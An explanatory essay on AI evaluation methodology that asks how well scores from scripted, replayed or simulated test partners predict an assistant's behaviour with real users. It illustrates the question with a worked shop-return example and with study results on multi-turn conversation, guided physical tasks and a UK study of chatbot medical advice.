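# How well AI evaluations with scripted or one-way test partners predict behaviour toward real people and other AI agents

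## What is a scripted or one-way test partner, and what would it mean for a result to carry over?

An AI evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do or how it behaves. The system under test is the AI model or agent whose behaviour the evaluation measures. Much of what these systems do involves another party, such as a customer, a patient, an opponent in a negotiation or another AI. Testing that behaviour requires a test partner, which is whatever takes the other side of the interaction, from a fixed text to a live person.

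Many AI evaluations use a test partner in place of the person or agent that the system will meet in use. A partner is scripted if its words, or the rule that produces them, are set before the test begins. It is one-way if it influences the system but does not respond to anything the system does. Developers, customers and regulators read the scores as evidence about behaviour toward real people and other AI agents. How well the scores support this use depends on the partner and on what the reader wants to conclude.

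### One return, nine partners

For example, a customer might tell a shop's chat assistant that they want to return a kettle bought three weeks ago. The assistant has to find the order, check it against the shop's 30-day rule and refund the right card.

The least responsive partner is a single prompt that contains the whole request, and the test ends after the assistant's answer. With a fixed transcript, the evaluator gives the assistant a conversation already under way, including replies the assistant may not have written, and scores only what it says next. Replay keeps the customer's side of an old conversation but lets the assistant write its own replies. If the recorded customer's second message was "it's order 4471", the assistant receives that line whether it has just asked for the order number or for a photograph of the product. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in longer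 conversations, includes fixed transcripts and replay, as well as a method in which templates release the facts of the case on a schedule, in set wording.

All four are static tests: the evaluator fixes the inputs in advance, so nothing the system says changes what its partner sends next. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer conversations with language models, distinguishes static tests from interactive ones, in which the next input depends on the system's reply. A test can have several turns and still be static. MT-Bench, a well-known set of two-question dialogues, is largely static.

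The other five partners are reactive, meaning that their next turn depends on what the system has just done. A bot with a fixed strategy reacts in the most limited way. Suppose the kettle has a scratch and the two sides haggle over a partial refund. The bot opens by demanding the full price and comes down by £2 whenever the assistant goes up by £2. Its offers respond to the assistant's offers, but it never revises the rule. The best-known fixed strategy is tit-for-tat, which in a repeated game cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a customer who is returning a kettle, has lost the receipt and writes short messages. It can answer questions that the evaluator didn't foresee. A role-player is a person with the same instructions. A real user is a customer who actually has a kettle to return. The fifth partner is another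 AI agent, which a customer might send to get the money back.

### Reaction, stakes and resemblance

Realism combines three separate properties: whether the partner reacts, whether it has anything at stake, and whether it resembles the population the evaluator cares about. This order is therefore not a scale of realism with the single prompt at the bottom.

| Test partner | Reacts to the system? | Has something at stake? | Whom does it resemble? |
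|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | No | No | Whoever wrote it |
| Fixed transcript | No | No | The original speakers, if there were any |
| Replay | No | No, though the recorded customer may have had | The recorded customer |
| Scheduled templates | No | No | Hardly anyone, in wording |
| Fixed strategy | Yes, by an unchanging rule | No | People who happen to follow the rule |
| Simulated user | Yes | No | An open question for each simulator |
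| Role-player | Yes | Usually a fee, but not the case itself | A person with somebody else's problem |
| Real user | Yes | Yes | One part of the user population |
| Another AI agent | Yes | Its owner may have | Other agents in use |

Whether a test partner can respond to the AI is separate from how lifelike it is otherwise. A replayed customer cannot respond, though it can be more lifelike than a simulated one in every other respect, while a tit-for-tat bot responds to every move but behaves like almost no real person.

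A simulated user can resemble a real one in some ways and not others. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) separates what users are trying to do with a message (their intent and the feedback they give), the state they bring to the conversation (emotion, identity, knowledge) and the surface of the text, such as its length and typing errors. A simulator might copy the typing errors well but still produce a customer who knows far too much about the returns policy. A simulated angry customer can also be consistent and instantly recognisable, but as *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) points out, that doesn't show how common such customers are. If half the test conversations feature angry customers and only one real customer in fifty is angry, the average score gives angry customers far too much weight.

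The difference between role-players and real users is often overlooked because tables of results count both as "human". A role-player asking for a refund on a £40 kettle never bought one, so if the assistant wrongly refuses, they can accept that and move on to the next task. Role-players also read the case from a card, so they have the order number and know what they are supposed to want. A real customer may have two orders open, may not have decided between a refund and a replacement, and can give up, phone the shop or lie about the date. *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (2023) predicts that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, will act out such scenarios without much engagement.

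Some designs fall in between. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), which studies customer-service chatbots that ask for extra information, gave six participants set queries but let them decide whether to answer the chatbot's additional questions. In most studies that compare stand-ins with people, the people are role-players of some kind. For example, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers in tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with paid participants.

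### A score belongs to a pair

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, settings or partners other than those tested. *Best Practice* (2026), written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluation bodies, says that a test of a customer-facing application, for example, should use prompts, a style of interaction and a level of task difficulty close to those in real use. The document also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity.

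A test's external validity always depends on which people and situations the result is meant to extend to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for experiments that randomly assign people to AI access, therefore tells researchers to state the population, task, setting and AI system that a finding covers, and to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration. Transfer means that a result carries over when the test partner changes.

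A little notation helps here. Write S(m, p) for the expected result over the conversations that model m and partner p produce together. If d is a whole conversation and s(d) its score, say 1 for a correct refund and 0 for anything else, then

S(m, p) = Σ P(d | m, p) · s(d),

where the sum runs over all possible conversations. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, use nearly the same quantity, the average success of an agent over its dialogues with a given set of users.

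The partner cannot drop out of this expression, because the partner writes half of every conversation. With q for the partner's turns and r for the model's replies, the probability of a conversation is a product of alternating terms:

P(d | m, p) = p(q₁) · m(r₁ | q₁) · p(q₂ | q₁, r₁) · m(r₂ | q₁, r₁, q₂) · …

In a static test, p(q₂ | q₁, r₁) reduces to p(q₂ | q₁) because the model's reply r₁ doesn't affect what comes next. In an interactive test the reply does affect what comes next, so the model partly determines which situations it faces.

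An invented example shows how much can hang on p. Suppose that customers differ in one respect only, whether they include the order number in their first message. Assistant A asks for a missing number and completes 90% of returns either way. Assistant B never asks, and completes 95% of returns when the number is there and 30% when it isn't. If a share x of customers leaves the number out, then

S(A, p) = 0.90 and S(B, p) = 0.95(1 − x) + 0.30x = 0.95 − 0.65x.

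B leads by five points when the partner always supplies the number (x = 0). When 40% of customers forget it, B completes 69% of returns and trails by 21 points. B falls behind once x passes about 8%, so any claim about how good B is has to specify the partner.

NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction about test questions. A score may describe performance on one fixed benchmark or estimate performance on the larger population of similar questions. Likewise, a score with one simulated customer may describe performance with that simulator or estimate performance with the shop's customers, but using it as an estimate requires additional evidence.

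### Five things a test might show

How much evidence of transfer an evaluator needs depends on the conclusion they want to draw. An absolute success rate, such as "B completes 95% of returns", needs the most. Bernard and Balog require the score with simulated users to be within some tolerance ε of the score with real users. To check this, the evaluator has to measure the same system on the same tasks with people from the intended population, and choose ε to suit how the score will be used. A shop that hires staff to handle failed returns would plan for 5% of cases based on B's test score, but with the forgetful customers described above, 31% would fail.

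A stand-in for real users can rank systems correctly even when its absolute scores are wrong. In Bernard and Balog's illustration, two agents score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators put the agents in the right order, but only the second comes near the true values. Accurate scores more reliably imply a correct ranking. If a stand-in gets every score right to within ε, it will correctly order any two systems whose scores with people differ by more than 2ε. Evidence for a ranking has to cover several systems, each measured with both the stand-in and real partners, and preferably systems that differ from one another as much as those the evaluator intends to compare. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) judges simulators separately on ranking and on absolute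 scores. Balog and Zhai's *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) calls the prediction of performance with real users the ultimate measure of a simulator, but because the book is about evaluation, it treats how well a simulator helps compare systems as a major criterion.

Often an evaluator only wants to know the direction of an effect, such as whether an assistant does better if it repeats the order details and waits for a "yes" before it pays out. The evaluator compares a system with the same system after a single change, so any bias that is equal in both conditions cancels out. But the change itself may work differently on different partners. A simulated customer may confirm every time, while a person in a hurry may close the chat. To show that the result carries over, the evaluator needs to run the same comparison with people. Failing that, the effect should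 at least have the same direction across test partners with different levels of patience.

One conversation can be enough to establish that a failure exists. If a simulated customer mentions two order numbers and the assistant refunds a stranger's card, the shop knows that this can happen. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments on similar grounds in 1983, arguing that a finding can be interesting because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does. The evaluator still has to argue that a real customer could write those messages and that the assistant could reach that point by itself. The second condition is easy to overlook with a fixed transcript, in which another model may have made the earlier mistakes. The conversation also doesn't show how often the failure happens, and a run without the failure doesn't show that it won't happen with people, who will write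 things that the simulator never did.

A matching success rate doesn't show that failures have the same cause. Suppose the assistant fails 30% of returns with both simulated customers and people, but the simulated failures happen because the customer keeps inventing order numbers, while the failures with people happen because the assistant misreads the 30-day rule. A developer who relied on the simulations would fix the wrong problem. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore scores simulators on their error in the success rate and, separately, on whether failures trace to the agent, the user or the environment in the same way as they do with people. Identifying the cause requires transcripts with both kinds of partner and, ideally, an experiment that removes the suspected cause and checks whether the failure goes away.

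### Why evaluators use stand-ins anyway

Evaluators use simulated partners partly because testing with real people takes so much time. Estimating a success rate of around 70% to within three percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 900 independent conversations. At ten minutes each, that is 150 hours of people's time for one version of one system, and developers change their systems often. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which is critical of current practice, still calls simulated users "operationally sensible" for this reason, while counting them as an additional source of doubt about validity. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaEval*, present a simulation framework that lets evaluators repeat tests, scale them up and run them in parallel, but they still regard studies with real users as important.

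Repeatability is a reason to use scripted or simulated partners even when money is not a constraint. A person who has returned the kettle once knows the procedure the second time, and next year's participants will be different people with different experience of chatbots. An evaluator can store a replay file and run it unchanged on next year's model. A simulated user is somewhat less stable than a replay file because its wording varies from run to run and the company that provides the underlying model may withdraw that model.

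Some tests would also put participants at risk. Nobody should begin by recruiting people in a suicidal crisis to find out how an assistant responds to them, or pensioners to find out whether it will help talk them out of their savings.

Simulated and replayed customers also give the evaluator more control. Real customers differ in tone, knowledge, patience and spelling all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these an assistant handled badly. With a simulated user, the evaluator can keep the kettle and the lost receipt and change only the politeness, at least as far as the simulator follows its instructions. Replay gives tighter control because two assistants receive exactly the same customer messages, so any difference in the results must come from the assistants or from chance. But a replayed customer who left out the order number will not supply it when an assistant asks.

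## What is lost when the test partner cannot react?

When an AI assistant makes a mistake early in a real conversation, it remains part of the conversation, and the other person may or may not correct it. In a static test with a fixed transcript, the assistant never has to deal with the mistakes it would have made itself. In a static test that replays a recorded customer's messages, it does, but those messages don't change in response.

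### How an early mistake reaches the last turn

Suppose the customer with the kettle gives order number 4471 and the assistant records it as 4417. In this invented example, the assistant makes an error like this in its first reply in 30% of conversations. It handles the last turn correctly in 90% of conversations where it made no error or the customer corrected it, and in 20% of those where the error was not corrected.

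A fixed transcript with a clean history gives a score of 90%, because the evaluator has removed every chance of an early error. Live customers who correct half of the errors leave one standing in 15% of conversations, so the score is

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 79.5%.

If customers never correct anything, the error stands in 30% of conversations, and the score falls to

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69%.

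Replay would also give 69% if the original conversation went smoothly, because the recorded customer had no reason to correct the assistant by saying "no, 4471". If the shop's real customers correct half of the errors, the clean transcript overstates the assistant's score by 10.5 points and replay understates it by the same amount.

The general form is

score = 0.90 − e · u · g,

where e is the share of conversations with an early error, u is the share of those errors that nobody corrects, and g is the amount by which an uncorrected error lowers the chance of success at the end (here 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70). If any of the three is close to zero, a clean transcript gives nearly the right answer.

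A clean transcript can also hide differences between systems. A more careful assistant that makes an early error in only 5% of conversations, but is otherwise the same, would also score 90% on the transcript. With customers who never correct errors, the more careful assistant would score 86.5% and the less careful one 69%.

The share of uncorrected errors depends on the assistant as well as the customer. An assistant that replies "I've found order 4417" instead of "I've found your order" gives the customer a chance to object if the number is wrong. A developer who makes the assistant repeat the order number would see no benefit in either static test, because the fixed transcript doesn't contain the new reply and the replayed customer's messages don't change in response to it.

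### What happens when a model inherits another model's conversation

*TurnFlow* tested these alternatives against a reactive partner. Its scenarios check whether a model tracks a user's requirements as they build up or change. In one, a gym owner who works alone and knows only basic HTML asks for a simple booking page, then adds online payments, recurring subscriptions and an analytics dashboard. Each request sounds reasonable, but by the end the model should say that the project is too big and suggest existing software or a developer.

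The reactive partner is a simulated user. A language model reads the assistant's reply and records what the assistant did, asked or missed. Fixed rules then choose the user's next move, such as correcting the assistant or filling in missing information, and a language model puts that move into words.

On 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 36.5% with this reactive user. It was 32.5% when the model received a ready-made history and only its final answer was scored, 35.0% with replay, and 43.5% when templates released the facts on a schedule. *TurnFlow* attributes the higher score with templates to their clarity, because a simulated user may leave out or reword facts and templates never do. A partner that can't react may therefore make a task easier by presenting the facts in an unusually organised way.

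The other three averages are too close to separate with much confidence. They correspond to 65, 70 and 73 passes out of 200, and a pass rate of around 36% on 200 cases has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Scoring only the final answer didn't inflate the result as it did in the kettle example, presumably because the histories contained replies from models that had often already gone along with a bad plan.

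The largest effect appeared when one model took over another's conversation. The researchers picked cases where two models had received opposite verdicts in their own conversations with the reactive user. They then gave one model material from the other's conversation and counted how often its verdict changed to match the other model's.

| What the target model received | Source had passed, target had failed | Source had failed, target had passed | Control: the model's own earlier conversation |
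|---|---|---|---|
| The user's turns only (replay) | 45.8% changed | 54.2% changed | 3.6% changed |
| The whole history, with only the final answer scored | 62.5% changed | 60.4% changed | 0.0% changed |

Giving the target the source's replies as well as the user's turns had a larger effect. This makes sense because the source model had by then agreed to the plan or objected to it. But the user's turns alone also had a strong effect. A simulated user writes different messages after meeting resistance than after being encouraged, so those messages partly reflect the source model's behaviour.

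Average pass rates can still agree because verdicts change in both directions. If 12 of 100 cases change from fail to pass and 12 from pass to fail, the pass rate stays the same although 24 verdicts are different. Replay may therefore lose little when an evaluator only wants a rough average, but a developer who uses it to learn which cases a model fails, and why, may end up studying another model's failures.

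A benchmark built on one model's transcripts could also distort comparisons by making other models look more like that model than they are. Suppose that model X passes 60 of 100 cases and model Y passes 40. X passes 40 cases that Y fails, Y passes 20 that X fails, and they agree on the rest. If Y is then tested on X's conversations, and half of the disagreements in each direction change to match X while the other results stay the same, Y gains 20 passes and loses 10. Its score rises to 50, and the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 10.

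The figures of 46% to 63% apply only to pairs of models that disagreed to begin with. Each of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 48, so each probably rests on about 48 pairs. The control reuses a model's own conversation, so it doesn't show how often a new conversation between the same model and the same simulated user would have changed the verdict. Some of the effect may come from using any different conversation, whichever model produced it.

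The reactive user was also a simulation, and no people took part as users. Three annotators rated 40 of its conversations at 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness, but a natural-sounding message can still come at a point where a real person would have said nothing. The simulator's rules largely determine how readily the user corrects the assistant, which is the quantity u in the kettle example. *TurnFlow* therefore shows that verdicts depend on the conversation that leads up to them, but not which of the four methods comes closest to real users. (How simulated and human users differ is the subject of a later section.)

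A, test partner that can react also does not guarantee a sound test. In a separate check of 40 scenarios, a language model that received the whole scenario and could improvise the user's part freely kept the intended test intact in only 3 conversations. It often ended the conversation too early or let a side issue replace the final question. A user whose moves were fixed in advance kept the test intact in 14 conversations, and the rule-guided reactive user did so in 35. In a scenario about choosing a children's camp, the user with fixed moves first said that only one camp was possible and then chose a different one. Replacing a script with a freely improvising simulator may therefore remove one source of error but introduce another.

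Fixed test cases also go out of date, because failures depend so much on the individual model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* that fixed cases exposed few or no failures in newer models, while testers that adapted to each model still found them. A near-perfect score on old test conversations may mean only that the model avoids earlier models' mistakes.

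### Why scripted conversations can be enough for translation

*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) found much less difference between scripted and live partners when it tested AI interpreters, which translate between two people who share no language. In the scripted version, the system translated a fixed six-turn conversation. In the live version, two simulated users read the translations and wrote their own replies, either following an outline of what to say in each turn or talking freely. A language model checked each translation against a list of yes-or-no criteria covering meaning, tone and social appropriateness.

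The comparison covered two interpreters and six language pairs, with 73 to 89 live conversations per combination. Live scores were significantly higher than scripted scores in only 4 of the 12 combinations, and the other eight showed no significant difference. Haznitrama and Oh conclude that scripts capture most of what live simulation measures, at a fraction of the cost.

The kettle formula suggests why, since g is small for translation and large for the gym owner's website. An interpreter can translate most sentences correctly without remembering much of the conversation. Letting one system see the earlier turns improved its score significantly for three of the six language pairs, by only 1.3 to 2.4 points. Each turn was also scored separately, so a bad translation in turn two had little effect on the scores for other turns. In *TurnFlow*, the verdict depends on the final answer, which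 depends on everything the model has accepted up to that point.

The interpreter also has little influence over the conversation, because the two users decide what to talk about and an adequate translation usually leads to much the same reply as an excellent one. By contrast, a shop assistant or a tutor asks questions and makes proposals, and the user's next message often answers them directly.

Both interpreters in the live comparison were also good. The stronger systems met 92% to 94% of the criteria in scripted conversations, so there were few errors to carry forward and little room for scores to differ. Two weaker systems, which met only about 45% to 47%, were tested only in scripted conversations. Their users would most often have received a confusing message and had to ask what it meant. When the judge assessed whole conversations for consistency and for whether they reached their goal,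 one weak system's score dropped from 45.0% to 40.7%, while the strongest system's dropped only from 94.3% to 93.1%. Errors that build up over a conversation seem to matter more for weak interpreters, so the agreement between scripted and live tests may not extend to them.

Finding 4 significant differences in 12 tests is also weaker evidence of equality than it may seem. If there were no real differences, fewer than one test in 12 would be expected to reach significance at the usual 5% level, and four in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. However, the criteria differed between versions. The researchers derived those for the free conversations afterwards, which may have made them easier to meet. Elsewhere in the study, a change in how the criteria were written accounted for most of a 16-point difference between single-turn and multi-turn scores, so differences in the criteria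 could also explain the small advantage of live conversations.

Ordinary chatbot use probably lies somewhere between these two cases. In *MultiTurnRoute*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed two large collections of conversations between real users and chatbots. Removing all earlier turns lowered the quality rating of the answer by at least 3 points on a 10-point scale for 58.7% of turns in one collection and 54.2% in the other. This suggests that the wrong history could make the answer worse in more than half of turns, though it doesn't show how often a different reply would have changed the user's next message.

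### How a model's own words affect its later answers

A model can go wrong over several turns even when the user never misleads it. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) showed this by giving models the same instructions in two ways. In one, the model received the complete task in a single message. In the other, a simulated user revealed it piece by piece, choosing and rewording the next piece to fit the conversation. Models did substantially worse when the task came in pieces. They answered before they had enough information, made unconfirmed assumptions and relied too much on their own earlier answers.

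*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including some newer ones, on 627 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. All five still did worse when the information arrived in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop in score ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so the best model on single prompts is not necessarily the one whose score falls least in a conversation.

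*TurnFlow* ran a similar check in the opposite direction. It took cases that models consistently failed in conversation and put all the user's information into one prompt. About half of the failures disappeared, so spreading the information across turns explained only some of the difficulty. Models recovered in 81% of cases that required them to keep track of changing constraints, but in only 2% of cases where they should have reopened an earlier decision, such as when a user with an unworkable business plan starts asking how to pitch to clients.

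Li and colleagues then examined how much a model's own earlier replies contribute. They took completed conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply before the last one with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average. On tasks graded pass or fail, however, 303 of 595 failures became passes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 passes became failures (14.7%). The pass rate rose from 69% to 75%, but about a quarter of all verdicts changed. The borrowed conversations also showed a modest change in the average and many changes in individual results.

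The effect wasn't just due to shorter conversations. In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated the neutral text until it was as long as the original replies, and the improvement was almost identical (0.068 compared with 0.069). Removing the earlier replies improved performance by 0.223 when the model had to call software functions but reduced it by 0.133 when the model had to write code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program help with writing the next one. One of the five models, DeepSeek V3.2, did worse on average without its own replies.

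To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse when it received the instruction in pieces than when it received it all at once. At least one edit improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, although most edits changed nothing. Each conversation had about six edits, so some of the improvements must be due to luck. When the researchers ran 60 of the strongest edits twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

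A fixed transcript also replaces the model's own replies. For half of the failures in the pass-or-fail tasks, changing those replies was enough to produce a correct answer. An evaluator who uses a transcript with well-written assistant turns should therefore expect to miss failures caused by the model's own earlier replies.

By replaying the user's messages, Li and colleagues isolated the direct effect of a model's earlier words on the model, but left out how a real user would react. A user who received nothing but "Acknowledged" would soon write something different, and that could make the model's later behaviour better or worse.

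### What happens when the assistant has to finish the job

The difference between static and live results is especially large for assistants that guide someone through a physical task. In *InteractiveWorld*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated home in which an assistant sees through a person's smart glasses and tells them what to do. A second AI model plays the person and is told to follow the assistant's guidance rather than its own ideas. The simulator then checks whether everything is where it should be. The simulated person completed every task with a perfect assistant and none without an assistant.

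The researchers also made a static version of the same 120 tasks. They stopped the recording just before the assistant had to act and asked one question, such as where the missing bottles were or what the person should do next. The results below are averages over the eight models that took both versions.

| Type of task | Static question answered correctly | Live task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding someone step by step | 43.8% | 12.5% |
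| Planning and adjusting a sequence of steps | 48.1% | 18.8% |
| Finding missing objects | 46.9% | 26.3% |
| Describing the scene for a blind person | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| Warning someone before a mistake | 67.5% | 28.1% |
| Helping with a decision | 65.0% | 60.6% |

Overall, the models answered 54% of the static questions correctly and completed 30% of the live tasks. The gap is almost zero for decisions, which often depend on a single judgement of the scene, and widest for warnings and step-by-step guidance. An assistant may correctly identify a problem when the evaluator pauses the video and asks whether something is wrong, but fail to mention it unprompted.

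The partner's reactions don't explain the whole difference, because the live version also requires the assistant to get several instructions right in a row. An assistant that gives the right instruction 80% of the time would get five in a row right only 33% of the time, even if the person's behaviour never depended on how well it explained them. A fairer comparison would have the assistant produce every instruction for a task in both versions and change only whether the person responds.

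The models' ranking also changed somewhat. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in both versions, with 62% on the static questions and 42% on the live tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 came last on the static questions, 12.5 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, but finished 7.5 points ahead of it on the live tasks. Each score rests on 120 tasks and one attempt at each static question, so differences of this size between two models could be partly due to chance. The static test seems to have identified the best model, but its scores are a poor guide to how often any of the models would complete the live tasks.

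Wang and colleagues also had three people replace the AI model that played the person in the simulated home, on 36 of the tasks and with four assistants. Each assistant's average success rate with these participants was within 6.5 percentage points of its rate with the AI model. The live scores therefore don't seem to depend much on that model. But the participants were playing a role in a simulator and had no job of their own to finish.

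### The older debate about scripted people

Researchers who study human conversation faced this choice long before language models existed. Many of their experiments pair the participant with a confederate, who works for the experimenter and often follows a script. This gives the experimenter control, because the confederate can present every participant with the same rare phrase or awkward request, which might rarely come up in natural conversation. But a confederate who knows the script and has already heard the same explanation from thirty participants may not listen the way a real partner would.

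In *Language in Dialogue* (2013), Anna Kuhlen and Susan Brennan reviewed the use of confederates in experiments. In their view, confederates work best when the experiment is about how people respond to unusual behaviour or uncommon wording, and when the confederate takes the initiative in the task. They considered confederates riskier as listeners, especially when the confederate knows more than a real listener would. A confederate who already knows the answer may nod at a muddled explanation, and the speaker then has no reason to improve it.

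A scripted customer who is returning a kettle works well for opening the conversation with an odd request, such as a refund to an expired card. The script is much less useful for finding out whether the customer has understood the assistant's explanation of how to pack and post the kettle.

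## Do tests of the AI alone predict what people achieve with its help?

A customer who has to pack and post a kettle needs correct instructions, but also has to understand and follow them. An evaluator can therefore measure the AI's behaviour, such as whether its instructions are correct, or the joint outcome, meaning how well the person does with the AI's help. To find out whether the AI made a difference, the evaluator also has to know how well people do without it.

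In most benchmarks, the evaluator gives the model a complete question and marks the answer, which measures only the AI's behaviour. Two large studies gave the same questions to AI models alone and to people using those models. In both, the AI's own score poorly predicted how well people did with its help.

### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms described in a short medical case. The study recruited participants online to match the make-up of the UK population and paid them £2.25 each. The ten cases ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each participant said what kind of care they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

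Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions for each case. A case counted as correct if the participant named at least one condition on its list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three AI models from 2024 or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave each model the full text of each case 60 times, with no user involved.

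| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% in every group | Under 44.2% in every group |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used an AI model. For example, if AI users named one in a third of cases, the control group would do so in about 47%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. About 43% of all those answers were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

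The AI's own score was much more misleading for conditions than for the level of care. The models alone averaged 94.9% on conditions, at least 60 percentage points higher than the people who used them. On the level of care, the models alone averaged 56.3%, and the difference between Llama 3 alone and its users was not statistically significant.

The scoring may have widened the gap between the AI alone and its users in naming conditions. One match was enough for a correct answer and there was no penalty for wrong guesses, so longer lists had a better chance. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a language model asked for every relevant condition can easily produce more. But this can't explain why the control group, scored the same way, did better than the AI users.

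### Where the right answer got lost

An answer could be lost when the user described the case, when the model replied, or when the user decided what to believe.

Bean and colleagues studied the first of these by reading 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked.

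The models then suggested a relevant condition less often than they had alone. GPT-4o suggested one in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Missing information explains some of this drop, but the models also made mistakes. One model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

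The largest loss came at the end. A simple formula gives a sense of its size:

joint outcome = c · k + (1 − c) · o,

where c is the share of conversations in which a relevant condition comes up, k is the share of those in which the user includes it in their answer, and o is the share of the other conversations in which the user names one anyway. With c at about 0.69 and the joint outcome below 0.345, k can be no more than about one half. If users found a relevant condition by themselves in 20% of the other conversations, k would be at most 41%.

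Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, summed up the result in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* as "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." That is somewhat generous to the AI. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors learn to ask about them. How well an AI behaves also depends on whether it asks the right questions and makes the most important possibility stand out. A test that starts with a complete description and accepts any match on a list measures neither skill.

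### Why exam questions and simulated patients gave little warning

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten cases and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' results.

The exam scores were higher than users' scores for identifying conditions in all 30 combinations of model and case, and higher than users' scores for choosing the level of care in 26. In several combinations, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The exam scores and users' scores were also largely uncorrelated, so the exams didn't indicate which cases users would find hard. Some exam scores were rough, however, because the number of questions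 per topic ranged from six to 40.

The second test replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o received the case and the two questions, with instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult one of the three models. Each combination of model and case ran ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. Their score for naming conditions was closer to real people's than the models' own scores were, but it was still at least 26 percentage points higher than real people's.

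The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. If each patient had an independent 57% chance of success, all ten would get the same result in fewer than one in 200 combinations. Because their results were nearly always identical, running more simulated patients would have added very little information about how different people cope.

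To see whether simulated patients at least had trouble with the same cases as people, the researchers fitted a straight line for each model:

people's score = a + b × simulated patients' score.

The slope b is how many points higher people's score is, on average, for each additional point in the simulated score. If the two scores were always equal, b would be 1. A slope near zero means that people did about as well on the cases where simulated patients failed as on those where simulated patients succeeded, so the simulated score doesn't help predict which cases people will get wrong.

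| Model consulted | Slope for conditions | Slope for level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.33 ± 0.25 |
| Llama 3 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Command R+ | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |

Each line is fitted to only ten cases, so the intervals are wide. For Command R+ and conditions, the slope could be anywhere from −0.52 to 0.50. None of the six intervals reaches 1, so the simulated scores don't track people's scores point for point, but a moderate relationship is still possible.

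The slopes for the level of care are slightly more encouraging than they look. Nearly every simulated score was 0% or 100%, so the slope is roughly the difference between people's average score on the cases that simulated patients always got right and their average score on the cases that simulated patients always got wrong. With GPT-4o, that difference was about 33 points. An evaluator could perhaps use such simulations to choose which cases to try with people first, but not to estimate how many people will succeed.

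This was one simple simulator with a short prompt, and others may do better. (Customer-service tests have also compared simulated users with people, and some researchers have trained simulators on human conversations.)

### How the wording of a question changes the result

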